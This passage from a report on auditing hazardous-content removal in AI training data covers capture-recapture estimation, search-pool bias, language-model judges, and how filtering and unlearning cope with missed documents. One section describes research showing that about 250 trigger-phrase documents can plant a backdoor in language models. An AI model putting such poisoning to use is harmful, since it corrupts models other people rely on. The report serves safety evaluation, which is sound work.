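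Ball and Daniel Manrique-Vallier replied with a list that the commission hadn't had, a government survey published in 2006 that named 20,468 victims and attributed 12,442 of them to the Shining Path. After matching it with the older lists and filling in missing perpetrators statistically, they counted 19,636 documented killings by the group, according to *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Ball works. That count was already higher than Rendon's estimate of all deaths, documented or not. Ball and Manrique-Vallier also objected that the nine regions were unrepresentative. *Supplemental Materials to "Reality and risk"* (Manrique-Vallier and Ball, 2020) reports that in five of the nine, Rendon's direct estimate was lower than the number of deaths on record, while the commission's never was.

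Rendon answered in a rejoinder titled *A truth commission did not tell the truth*. He called the merged data provisional and pointed out that its counts for the state in the nine regions were 10% lower than those the commission had reported. Those regions held 44% of the recorded deaths, he wrote, and covered five of the country's seven larger regions. He also compared his estimate with the documented count of 17,687, taken before missing perpetrators were filled in. That count was inside his interval and much closer to 18,341 than to 31,331. His strongest criticism was of the subtraction itself, which in 26 regions implied a negative number of Shining Path killings for at least one pattern of overlap under the commission's chosen models. He found that the method met the commission's own standards in only one of 58 regions, and asked for a retraction.

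Negative deaths are a real defect in the subtraction method, even if Rendon's estimate is too low. But a documented count is a minimum, so its closeness to his estimate supports him only if almost every killing was already on a list. The count with perpetrators filled in, 19,636, is also inside his interval, but the total could then be at most 21,045, so the lists would have to include at least 93% of all the killings. That is hard to reconcile with their overlap. Only 4,340 of those killings appeared in both the 2003 data and the later survey, while 6,294 appeared only in the first and 9,002 only in the second. With just 1,409 undocumented killings, the odds ratio between the two sources would be about 0.1, meaning that killings recorded in one source were much less likely to be recorded in the other. HRDAG notes that independence would imply about 13,000 undocumented killings and a total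 near 32,700, but warns against relying on this simple estimate because the sources weren't independent. Errors in matching names could also change the counts. For Rendon's estimate without filled-in perpetrators to be possible, the team would have had to miss at least 2,600 matches, on top of the 4,091 they found.

Later in 2019, Manrique-Vallier and colleagues published a new analysis of all seven lists, which held 34,962 distinct victims. They used a model that sorts victims into hidden classes with different chances of appearing on each list. Their results changed considerably with how they divided the data. They estimated about 80,600 deaths without regions (using six lists), about 64,200 with 12 regions, and 59,900 with 26. In one part of the Ayacucho department, a log-linear model gave an estimate of 7,699 killings by the state and the class model gave 4,367, although both used the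 same 3,533 documented cases. To keep the results from influencing the boundaries, one of the three researchers drew the smaller regions without seeing the results, while the other two ran the calculations.

Their recommended total was 58,234 deaths, with an interval of 56,741 to 61,289. They also produced a total of 65,958, with an interval of 61,462 to 75,387. The intervals don't overlap, even though the data and the type of model were the same. The main difference was what the team assumed beforehand about how likely victims were to be listed, which still affected the result with nearly 35,000 victims documented. For the lower total, they mildly favored higher chances of being listed. For the higher one, they treated all chances as equally plausible in most regions.

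The conclusion about who killed more people was more stable. The Shining Path was estimated to have killed about 34,000 people under both assumptions, and the probability that it had killed more than the state was close to 100% under the first and about 90% under the second. Similarly, when an auditor compares two languages, several models may give different numbers of misses but all show more in the same language.

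The reply to Rendon also suggests a simple check for a removal search. Suppose the estimate based on the three detectors in the invented corpus is 2,000 misses. If a later search finds 3,000 new hazardous documents in the remaining pool, the auditor can tell, without a better model, that the estimate was too low.

### Varying the assumption

As with two searches, the auditor can report how much the answer depends on the untested assumption. For three searches, let *r* be the odds ratio between A and B among the documents C misses, divided by the odds ratio among those it catches. The standard formula assumes that *r* is 1. For any other value, the auditor multiplies the formula's estimate of the misses by *r*. All the rows below fit the seven counts from the invented corpus perfectly.

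| Assumed *r* | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 (standard formula) | 2,000 | 95% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 90% |
| 6 (true value) | 12,000 | 76% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 66% |

It is hard to decide which rows to take seriously. An auditor might consider a ratio of 2 generous and so report a recall of at least 90%. But shared blind spots can make the ratio much higher, and the three detectors' results would not show this.

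A simpler assumption may be easier to defend. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* reanalyses four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war of 1999, which together documented 4,400 deaths. The standard four-list assumption gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. The paper's preferred estimate assumes only that two of the lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent. The two organisations had interviewed refugees separately and covered similar areas, and neither had tried to seek out or avoid the other's witnesses. Their lists contained 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, which gives an estimate of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,690 deaths, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. The other two lists add known deaths but don't affect this estimate.

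Human Rights Watch chose some places to visit because of reports of abuse, so its list could have overlapped with the other one more than chance would predict. The paper therefore repeats the calculation with increasing amounts of positive dependence. The estimate rises to 10,534, then 11,588, then 12,942 at the strongest level the paper considers. To reach 16,941, the dependence would have to be much stronger. Two earlier surveys estimated 12,000 and 8,000 deaths, with wide intervals, so they don't settle which assumption is better.

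An auditor with several detectors could likewise rely on the two that are most plausibly independent, such as a keyword list and a metadata search. The auditor has to choose them based on how the detectors work, not on which pair gives the most convenient answer. If no assumption is defensible, the paper recommends not publishing an estimate.

### Using document features

Separate estimates for each language can deal with detectors that specialise by language. But grouping becomes impractical when an auditor also wants to account for length, format, age and source, because many groups would contain only a few documents. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* replaces the groups with statistical models. For each combination of features *x*, the models estimate three shares among the documents found: the share that the first search found, *q*₁, the share that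 the second found, *q*₂, and the share that both found, *q*₁₂. The estimated chance that at least one search finds such a document is

γ(*x*) = *q*₁₂ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂).

Each document found then counts as 1/γ documents. In the three-language example, the detectors together find 91.9% of the documents in each language, so each one counts as about 1.09, and the 27,570 documents found represent 30,000.

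Errors in the three shares would normally carry over directly to the total. The method adds a correction, so that the remaining error comes mainly from those errors multiplied together. Two errors of 10%, for example, might contribute about 1%. The method can also work with a poor model for one of the searches if certain other parts are accurate, which is why the paper calls it doubly robust. In simulated populations of 5,000, it had less bias than the uncorrected version when the shares were hard to estimate. *drpop* (2021) provides software for the method.

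The correction deals with errors in estimating the shares, but it doesn't fix a wrong assumption that the detectors are independent. If the recorded features leave out whatever makes a document hard to catch, the detectors will still be dependent among documents with the same features. For example, an auditor who records language but not writing style won't account for plainly worded forum posts that both detectors tend to miss.

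Recording too many features can also make the method fail. A keyword list or classifier normally gives the same answer every time it is run on a document, so a detailed enough description of the text would determine whether each detector catches it. The method requires that, for every combination of features, there is some chance that both searches catch a document. A very detailed description would create many combinations where there is no such chance. The features therefore have to be coarse enough that, among documents with the same features, each detector catches some and misses others.

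No choice of features can meet that requirement for the 10,000 documents in the invented corpus that every detector misses, so the estimated total would still be 40,000.

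## Pooling the results of several searches for judgment

In pooling, an auditor merges the top results of several searches into a judgment pool, labels the documents in it, and assumes that everything outside it is harmless. Capture-recapture uses the same searches but tries to estimate how many hazardous documents they all missed. Researchers have used pooling to evaluate search engines for decades, and they have tested how far its assumption can be trusted.

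### Why a pool can rank searches without measuring recall

Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen described pooling in 1975. It became standard through the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of annual workshops that began in 1992. Teams run their search systems on the same documents and the same topics, which are written descriptions of what someone wants to find. For each topic, the organisers merge the top results from each system, often the first 100, and assessors judge the merged set. In the main task of the eighth TREC, assessors judged, for each topic, about 2,500 of the 528,155 documents, or less than half a percent.

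Suppose an auditor of the invented corpus makes a pool from everything that A or B flagged and labels all 4 million documents correctly.

| Search | Hazardous documents caught | Recall against the pool | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 83.3% | 60% |
| B | 24,000 | 66.7% | 48% |
| A and B together | 36,000 | 100% | 72% |

Every figure in the third column is too high by the same factor, 50,000/36,000, or about 1.39. The pool therefore still compares the systems correctly, which is what TREC was set up to do. A catches 25% more hazardous documents than B, no matter how many both have missed.

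But the joint search always has 100% recall against the pool, however many hazardous documents the corpus holds, because the pool contains only the documents that search found. Suppose the auditor adds a multilingual detector, which finds 3,000 hazardous documents that A and B missed. The pool now holds 39,000, and the original search's recall against it falls to 36,000/39,000, or 92.3%, though its true recall is still 72%. If the developer then removes the 3,000 new documents, recall against the pool returns to 100%, while true recall rises to only 78%.

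### Leaving one system out

The first large study of this problem, Zobel's *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998), analyzed early TREC results and found that comparisons between systems appeared reliable but that recall was overestimated. According to TREC's 2007 guidelines for its track on legal searches, the pools had probably captured, on average, only 50% to 70% of the relevant documents for a topic.

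Zobel also tested whether a pool was fair to a system that had not contributed to it. For each contributing system, he deleted the relevant documents that it alone had added to the pool, then rescored the system. A large drop would mean new systems score too low, because nobody has judged the documents that only they find. Scores fell by an average of 0.5% for one collection and 2.2% for another. Changing the assessors can alter scores by that much, so researchers considered the collections safe to reuse.

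The two findings are compatible. According to a TREC summary of the study, the missing relevant documents were spread fairly evenly across systems but very unevenly across topics. The ranking stays fair because the systems were affected about equally. In a removal audit, kinds of hazard take the place of topics, so a pool could contain nearly all the hazardous documents on one subject and few of those on another.

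### When the collection outgrows the pool

Assessors can judge only a limited number of documents, so pools stayed about the same size or shrank while collections grew. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) showed how this affects a pool, using AQUAINT, a collection of about a million news stories. Its organisers had pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 sets of results.

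One of those sets came from a system that built its queries from the 250 most frequent terms in documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Most other systems started with the words in the topic. The system's score was slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant documents that no other system had contributed, a higher share than for any earlier system in TREC's main collections. Without them, its score fell by 23%. The next largest fall was 12%, for the best system in the pool, and all the others fell by 8% or less.

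The unusual system had found relevant documents that didn't use the expected words. On average, a word from the topic's title appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT, but in only 53% of those that this system alone had found. In the older collection, with the same 50 topics, the figure for known relevant documents was 59%. Different assessors and kinds of document could have contributed to the gap between the collections, but Buckley's team thought it much more likely that the AQUAINT pool had left out relevant documents with fewer title words.

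This happens because search systems rank documents containing the title words first. When a collection doubles, it has about twice as many of those documents, so they fill the top 55 places and push other relevant documents below the cut-off. A pool of hazardous text could fail in the same way. If most of the detectors give high scores to technical vocabulary, the highest-scoring documents in a large corpus will be virology papers, and a keyword list will appear to have excellent recall because the pool contains few hazardous documents without keywords.

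Buckley and colleagues also examined two collections of 25 million web pages. The last column below gives the average fall in score in the leave-one-out test.

| Collection | Documents | Judged per topic | Share of judged documents that were relevant | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, mostly news | 528,155 | 2,508 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 756 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Web pages, 2004 | 25,000,000 | 1,189 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
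| Web pages, 2005 | 25,000,000 | 906 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

The researchers thought the 2005 collection was probably biased too, although it looks only slightly worse than AQUAINT in the last column. Nearly all the contributing systems had searched for the title words, so they found the same documents and missed the same ones. Leaving out one system changed little because the others had already supplied most of its results. The share of judged documents that were relevant, in the fourth column, is more informative. It was almost a quarter, so the assessors probably stopped well before the relevant documents ran out.

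The damage is easier to see in more recent web collections, which have even shallower pools. Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, repeated the leave-one-out test on collections pooled to a minimum depth of 12 or 20 documents. On one common measure, the average score fell by 23% and 18%, compared with about 1% for an older collection. When they left out all of a research group's results together, the falls grew to 49% and 43%. Systems from one group tend to find the same documents, so when only one system is left out, the others still put those documents in the pool.

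Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant can lower the score of a new type of system most. Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023) describes a neural search system tested on a collection of COVID-19 papers. Assessors had never judged 22% of the documents in its top ten. The system scored 0.652 when those documents were counted as irrelevant and 0.735 once people had judged them.

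### Sampling a deeper pool

Assessors who can't judge a deep pool in full can judge a random sample of it. Inferred average precision, a measure proposed in 2006, uses such a sample to estimate how well a system puts relevant documents near the top of its ranking. That year, organisers of a TREC web-search task drew samples of 200 documents per topic from pools up to 1,252 documents deep. The scores correlated highly with those from an ordinary pool 50 deep, though Soboroff (2007) reported that the systems ranked somewhat differently. The measure is flawed as an estimate of recall, because a system that happens to retrieve every relevant document in the sample gets a perfect score even if many other relevant documents were not sampled.

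The TREC Legal Track needed actual recall figures, because parties to a lawsuit have to produce all the relevant documents. It used nearly 7 million records from tobacco companies. In its first year, 2006, assessors had judged fewer than 20% of the relevant documents on average, by one participant's estimate. The organisers responded in 2007 by taking up to 25,000 documents or more from each system and sampling them unevenly. If *h* is the best rank that any system gave a document, the chance of judging it was

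*C*/*h*, or 1 if that is smaller,

where the organisers chose *C* to fit the number of documents they could afford to judge. They then corrected for the uneven sampling with Horvitz-Thompson weights.

This makes deep pools practical to label. If an auditor ranked the 4 million flagged documents in the invented corpus and set *C* to 1,000, they would label everything in the top 1,000, one document in ten around rank 10,000, and one in 4,000 at the bottom. They would need about 9,300 labels in total. The drawback is that a single hazardous document sampled at the bottom would add 4,000 to the estimate.

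By 2008 the track was accepting up to 100,000 documents per topic from each system, and its pools held between about 620,000 and 1.6 million documents. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the pools contained an average of 82,403 relevant documents per topic. Keyword queries that lawyers had negotiated found 24% of them on average, ranging from 0.1% to 88%. Even these pools were too shallow for some topics. In the typical system's list, more than a tenth of the documents between ranks 75,001 and 100,000 were still relevant.

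The organisers also mixed in random documents that no system had returned, to test the assumption that everything outside the pool was irrelevant. They excluded one topic with suspicious labels. Across the other 25, assessors judged 889 of these documents and marked eight as relevant. Scaled up, this gives an estimate of roughly 50,000 relevant documents per topic outside the pool, compared with about 59,000 inside it for the same topics. If that estimate is right, the pools missed nearly half of the relevant documents.

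But the eight labels may have been mistakes. The organisers reread the only document marked "highly relevant" and did not think it was relevant. They had reached the same conclusion about all three documents marked relevant in a similar sample the year before, so the rate of about 1% might be how often assessors wrongly mark a document as relevant. In that case the pools could have been nearly complete. Without more careful labels, we can't tell from the sample whether the eight documents were relevant, and an auditor looking for much rarer documents would have the same difficulty.

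Relevance labels can change when new assessors judge the same documents. When new assessors reread 116 documents that earlier ones had called relevant, they called 66 of them relevant. For one topic, the estimated number of relevant documents rose from 83 in 2007 to 36,821 in 2008. Oard and colleagues could not say how much of such differences came from the assessors, from chance in the sample, or from the deeper pool and different systems.

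### Unique contributions as a warning sign

An auditor can use the leave-one-out test to look for gaps in a removal search. Suppose the multilingual detector catches 12,000 hazardous documents, including 9,000 that A or B had already caught. Its recall against the full pool is 12,000/39,000, or 31%. Removing the 3,000 documents that only it found lowers its recall to 9,000/36,000, or 25%, a relative drop of 19%. As in AQUAINT, a system with a modest score has found many documents that the others missed.

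Nearly all of the 3,000 documents that only the multilingual detector found would be in languages that A and B can't handle, whereas the 6,000 that B added to A's results were of a kind A often catches. This suggests that there are more undiscovered documents in those languages, and perhaps others in formats that no detector has covered. Missing the 3,000 documents means that the original search's recall was at most 92.3%, and the languages they are in give a reason to expect it to be lower.

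The absence of unique documents is much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer replaces B with four retrained versions of A. All five detectors catch the same 29,950 hazardous documents, and each catches another 50 that the others miss. The pool holds 30,200, and each detector's recall against it is 99.3%. Leaving out a detector's unique documents lowers its recall by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The pool looks complete by this test even though it contains only 60% of the hazardous documents.

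With only two detectors, the test repeats the capture-recapture calculation. Leaving A's unique documents out of the pool lowers A's recall against it from 83.3% to 75%, and leaving out B's lowers B's recall from 66.7% to 60%. Both are relative drops of 10%, which matches the share of hazardous documents that A and B had missed according to the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two calculations use the same three counts, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

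An auditor can also search for unique documents. Buckley and colleagues did this for a collection of 250,000 web pages whose pool they believed was nearly complete. They built a new search from relevant documents in another collection and had an assessor judge the first 15 unjudged results for each topic. The assessor found less than one new relevant document per topic on average. The assessor also rejudged five old documents per topic, to check that the new labels followed roughly the same standard as the old ones. In a removal audit, the auditor could build the new search from hazardous documents from a source the developer never used.

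### Language models as judges

Pooling was designed to limit the cost of human judgment. Language models have made judging much cheaper, and several studies support using them for it. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) reported that models labelled search results for Microsoft's Bing as accurately as human labellers, at a fraction of the cost. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model labels for 77 sets of results submitted to TREC. The systems ranked similarly under both kinds of label, although the people applied stricter criteria.

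Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert judged a whole collection and was scored against a second expert's labels, the first would get about 65% on both recall and precision.

The case against replacing human judges with models depends on the kinds of mistakes models make. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi and colleagues (2024) found that many models tended to accept passages containing the query's words, even when the passages didn't answer the query. The same preference biased the AQUAINT pool, so a model judge could reinforce that bias. Li and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggests a related weakness in judging hazardous science, since a model's direct harm scores barely changed when the team altered the values that made a procedure work.

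Model judges can also favour systems that resemble them. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that model judges were biased towards search systems that used language models for ranking. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, objected to the conclusions drawn from the TREC comparison. They pointed to a system that ordered its results with a model judge and ranked far higher under model labels than under human ones.

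If the judge and the detector are the same model, the detector's measured recall is 100% whatever the corpus contains. A partial resemblance between them also inflates recall, but is harder to notice. Suppose the auditor's judge recognises 90% of the hazardous documents that A or B caught, but only 20% of those in their blind spots. Ignoring false alarms, it confirms 32,400 of the original 36,000 documents and 600 of the multilingual detector's 3,000 new ones. Recall against the pool is then 32,400/33,000, or 98.2%, instead of 92.3%, because the judge has rejected most of the documents that show a blind spot exists.

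This could easily happen in practice. Llama 3.3 70B helped build both detectors in the *Deep Ignorance* search. If an auditor then used Llama to judge a pool that included other detectors' results, Llama would tend to reject the kinds of hazardous document it had missed earlier. Newer models are probably more accurate than those in the 2024 studies, but the circularity remains if they make the same mistakes as the detector.

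Model judges are therefore safer for comparing two versions of a keyword list than for estimating how much both have missed. An auditor can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different model family and hiding which detector found each document. Experts should read a random sample of the documents the judge rejected, with extra ones that only one search found, because a shared blind spot would show up there.

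### A pooling procedure for a removal audit

1. **Run several different searches.** The developer freezes the corpus and the removal search. The auditor then adds searches that should fail for different reasons, such as a multilingual detector, a metadata search, and a search built from independently collected hazardous documents. Each must cover the whole corpus, not just another search's results.

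2. **Let the depth vary.** The auditor ranks each search's results and labels them in batches, continuing for as long as the batches contain enough hazardous documents. Where a share *x* of a batch is hazardous, each further find costs about 1/*x* labels, a rationale that Yang and colleagues describe for a similar stopping rule. Depth should also vary by language and subject. *Query-specific Variable Depth Pooling via Query Performance Prediction* (2023) does something similar for search engines, setting each query's depth from a prediction of how many relevant documents its top results contain. A method called move-to-front pooling saves labels by going next to whichever search has just produced a relevant document. In one test by Buckley and colleagues, it recovered 79% of the relevant documents in a pool while assessors read 48% of the irrelevant ones. Below the point where full labelling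 stops, the auditor can sample with known probabilities, as the Legal Track did.

3. **Leave out one family of searches at a time.** Classifiers built on the same base model or trained on the same papers count as one family. The auditor removes the hazardous documents that only that family found, recalculates its recall, and reads those documents to see what they share. If most of them are in one language or format, the developer should extend the search there and run the audit again on the new version.

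4. **Sample outside the pool.** However varied the searches are, the pool can't show what all of them missed. In the invented corpus, 11,000 hazardous documents remain outside even after the multilingual detector has run, and a random sample of 300,000 documents from there would contain about eight. Once experts have confirmed them, the auditor calculates an upper bound on the misses as in an ordinary elusion test.

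## Checking whether the missed documents matter to the trained model

An auditor who knew that exactly 14,000 hazardous documents remained in the invented corpus still wouldn't know how dangerous a model trained on it would be. The model might learn a hazardous procedure from a handful of those documents, or work it out from harmless ones. It might also be trained on thousands of documents about the procedure and learn very little. Researchers have tested this by training models on data with different amounts of unwanted text left in and measuring what the models learned.

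### How many documents it takes to learn something

Suppose a model learns a procedure only if at least 10 documents describe it, and a search removes 72% of the documents about every procedure.

| Documents describing the procedure | Left after the search | Learned without the search | Learned after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 1 | No | No |
| 20 | about 6 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 28 | Yes | Yes |

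The search makes a difference only for procedures that appear in 10 to 35 documents. In general, if a model needs *T* documents to learn a fact and the search has recall *R*, the search prevents the model from learning facts that appear in at least *T* but fewer than *T*/(1 − *R*) documents. With *T* = 10 and 99% recall, that range is 10 to just under 1,000. The formula is a simplification, because real models learn gradually, *T* varies with the fact and the model, and the search removes no documents about a fact that appears only in a blind spot. But without some idea of *T*, we can infer little from the number of misses about what the model will know.

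Models can learn little from a large amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data. By the rough estimate given earlier, that data included about 3.9 million documents of hazardous biology, broadly defined. The model correctly answered 43% of four-option questions on the subject, where guessing would get 25%. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In early experiments, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to an educational corpus.

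Other experiments show that models can learn from very few documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in their input. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

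If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, the elusion rate would be a misleading measure of risk. A developer who doubled the corpus by adding harmless text would halve the elusion rate, but the model would learn just as much from the same 14,000 missed documents.

The result may well not carry over to papers about a laboratory method. The poisoned documents all taught one simple association, and nothing else in the corpus contradicted it. Papers about a laboratory method use different words from one another, cover different parts of the work and assume background knowledge. A model might need far more than 250 of them to learn the method, or it might need only one clear protocol if ordinary biology texts had already taught it the background.

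### Models trained with stronger and weaker filters

The most direct evidence on filtering comes from models that differ only in how their developers filtered the data. O'Brien's team trained one model without filtering and four with different combinations of their keyword list and classifier. For each filtered model, they chose a filter for the 500 billion tokens of main training and a filter, sometimes the same one, for the 50 billion tokens of the final stage. The classifier was strict here, removing any document that scored above 0.0105.

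They tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of weapons-relevant biology, in two ways. The first was ordinary multiple choice, using 868 questions that other models couldn't reliably answer from the options alone. In the second, they didn't show the model the options together, but measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing gives 25% on both.

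| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Keywords | Keywords, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% |

All four filters lowered the scores, but the table doesn't show which was best. With 868 questions, each multiple-choice score has a margin of error of about three points either way from chance alone. The paper also reports 34.7% elsewhere for the model in the second row.

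These results help answer a question the keyword test left open, which is whether the classifier returned many hazardous documents to the final stage of training. Adding the classifier at that stage didn't measurably raise the hazard scores, so it probably either returned few hazardous documents or returned ones that taught the model little.

The comparison can't do the same for hazardous documents that lack the keywords, because those documents stayed in the training data of all five models. It also leaves out the loosest filter, which removed only 0.94% of the main training documents. The team has released the model trained with that filter, so other researchers could test it.

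Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models with and without filtering out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons content. With filtering, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Allowing for the stated errors, the reduction was between about 28% and 39%.

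That third isn't a measure of the search's recall, because removing the same documents can reduce the margin by different amounts on different tests. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the keyword filter cut the margin above chance by 42% on the multiple-choice test and eliminated it on the other. The remaining margin in Anthropic's test could have come from missed documents, ordinary chemistry and biology, or clues in the answer options.

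### How label errors weaken a filter

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest models, the unfiltered model would need about 30 times less if the filter had removed whole documents, and more than 7,000 times less if it had removed individual tokens.

The document classifier nevertheless had the higher F1 score, 0.94 compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. Each score measured how well the classifier matched its own kind of label, either document labels or token labels. A document filter can match document labels almost perfectly and still leave in every medical passage that appears in a document about something else, which probably explains much of the difference.

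To study errors, they started with a token classifier that disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time, and flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and a share *r* of its decisions are flipped, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

Flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Small increases in error made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but had less effect when it was already high.

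This makes sense if learning depends on how much hazardous text is left. A drop in recall from 99% to 95% leaves five times as much in the data, while a drop from 60% to 56% leaves only 10% more. The last few points of recall may therefore matter most for a developer with a good search, and they are the hardest for an auditor to verify.

Random flips leave a little of every medical topic in the data, but a real search with a blind spot may remove one topic almost completely and leave another untouched. A model could learn entire procedures from the 10,000 blind-spot misses in the invented corpus, even if the same number of random misses would have taught it very little.

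Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, because larger models could learn the subjects developers wanted to keep from the remaining text. Removing more text still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Training a stronger classifier on a weak classifier's labels was less reliable. The stronger token classifier outperformed the weak one that had labeled its training data, but the stronger document classifier did worse than its weak counterpart. A developer who trains a large document classifier this way can't assume that it will overcome the errors in the labels.

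In all these experiments, which used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn dangerous skills from the few examples that the filter misses.

### Unlearning from an incomplete set of examples

If a search is used to filter training data, the model can still learn from every document the search missed. In unlearning, the model has already trained on the missed documents, but suppressing what it learned from the documents the search found may also suppress what it learned from similar documents it missed.

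Early experiments used image classifiers and were discouraging. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in a standard collection. They turned a few pixels white in the corner of each poisoned image and gave it the wrong label, so that the model would misclassify any image with the same mark. To simulate a developer who had found only some of the poisoned images, they removed those images and retrained the model from scratch. Even removing 400 of the 500 didn't eliminate the effect.

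The result depended on what the model learned from the bad data. In a second test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures, and retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the mislabelled images. By contrast, a method that weakens the parts of the network most closely tied to the known bad examples removed the poison's effect when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned data, but did not help with the swapped labels. It also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about nine points on average.

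Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attributed the difference to how much the bad examples have in common. Poisoned images share a mark and a label, so a model can relearn the whole pattern from a few that remain. Missing a randomly mislabelled image affects only that image, because such images have nothing in common. Their method adds spare neurons to the network, steers the corrupted examples into them and then deletes those neurons. They averaged results over three kinds of corruption, with the developer finding between 10% and 100% of the bad images. The original model correctly labelled 35% of the corrupted images, a retrained model 54% and REM 81%.

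The same distinction probably applies to hazardous text. If hundreds of documents describe the same procedure, a few missed copies might be enough to teach it, but a missed document with a unique fact can teach only that fact. The comparison is loose because the labels in the image experiments were false and the goal was to restore the right answer, while hazardous papers are dangerous because they are correct.

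Unlearning has worked nearly as well when part of each document was missing. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a model that scored 63.9% on hazardous biology questions. Unlearning with the full text of a set of papers lowered the score to 32.3%. With 30% of the tokens in each paper hidden, the score was 33.8%, and with the papers rewritten by a language model, it was 31.4%. Hiding more than about 30% made unlearning less effective. The team suggest that the remaining technical terms were enough to guide unlearning, because it worked about as well with only the terms that a model had identified as most important.

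This is reassuring for a developer whose software garbles or truncates some of the text. But every paper was still in the set, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when whole documents are missing. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which a small subset of the documents was enough. Such a subset may cover the same subjects as the whole collection, whereas the documents that a removal search finds may leave out entire subjects. Goel's team likewise assumed that the known bad examples were a random sample of all the bad examples, but the removed set is not a random sample of the hazardous documents in a corpus.

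A more recent method also did well with image classifiers. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded the direction in which the full training data was pushing the model's weights. They subtracted the contribution of the data they wanted to keep, moved the weights in the opposite direction to what remained, reset the most affected weights and retrained on the data they were keeping. With 100 poisoned images, this largely corrected the model even when the developer had identified only 10. In language models, the method could make a model forget 1% of a set of fictional authors. At 5% and 10%, the model forgot the authors but also became less useful. The language-model tests measured whether the model forgot named people, not whether the method could make up for an incomplete search.

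### Training methods that tolerate misses

Some researchers try to make missed documents less harmful during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues reserve part of the network for hazardous text. Documents labelled hazardous update only the weights in that part, and the developer deletes those weights after training. An unlabelled hazardous document can still change any weight, but the reserved part already handles its subject, so the document should have less effect on the rest of the network.

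Shilov's team tested this by removing one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method achieved a better trade-off between forgetting the unwanted subject and keeping the others than filtering did. Both tests used small models and broad subjects. It is easier to separate a broad subject from other data than to separate a few thousand dangerous papers from the rest of virology.

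DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026, uses the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The model became worse at medicine in general, including on PubMed text it was never trained on. These steps might therefore counteract what a model learns from similar documents that the filter missed.

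Their main comparison doesn't test that directly, because it keeps the document filter fixed and measures how much fine-tuning undoes the protection. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with suppression needed 2.09 million tokens of PubMed text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, roughly 20 times the 100,000 or so that a model with filtering alone needed. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

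### Whether a capability test can replace a recall estimate

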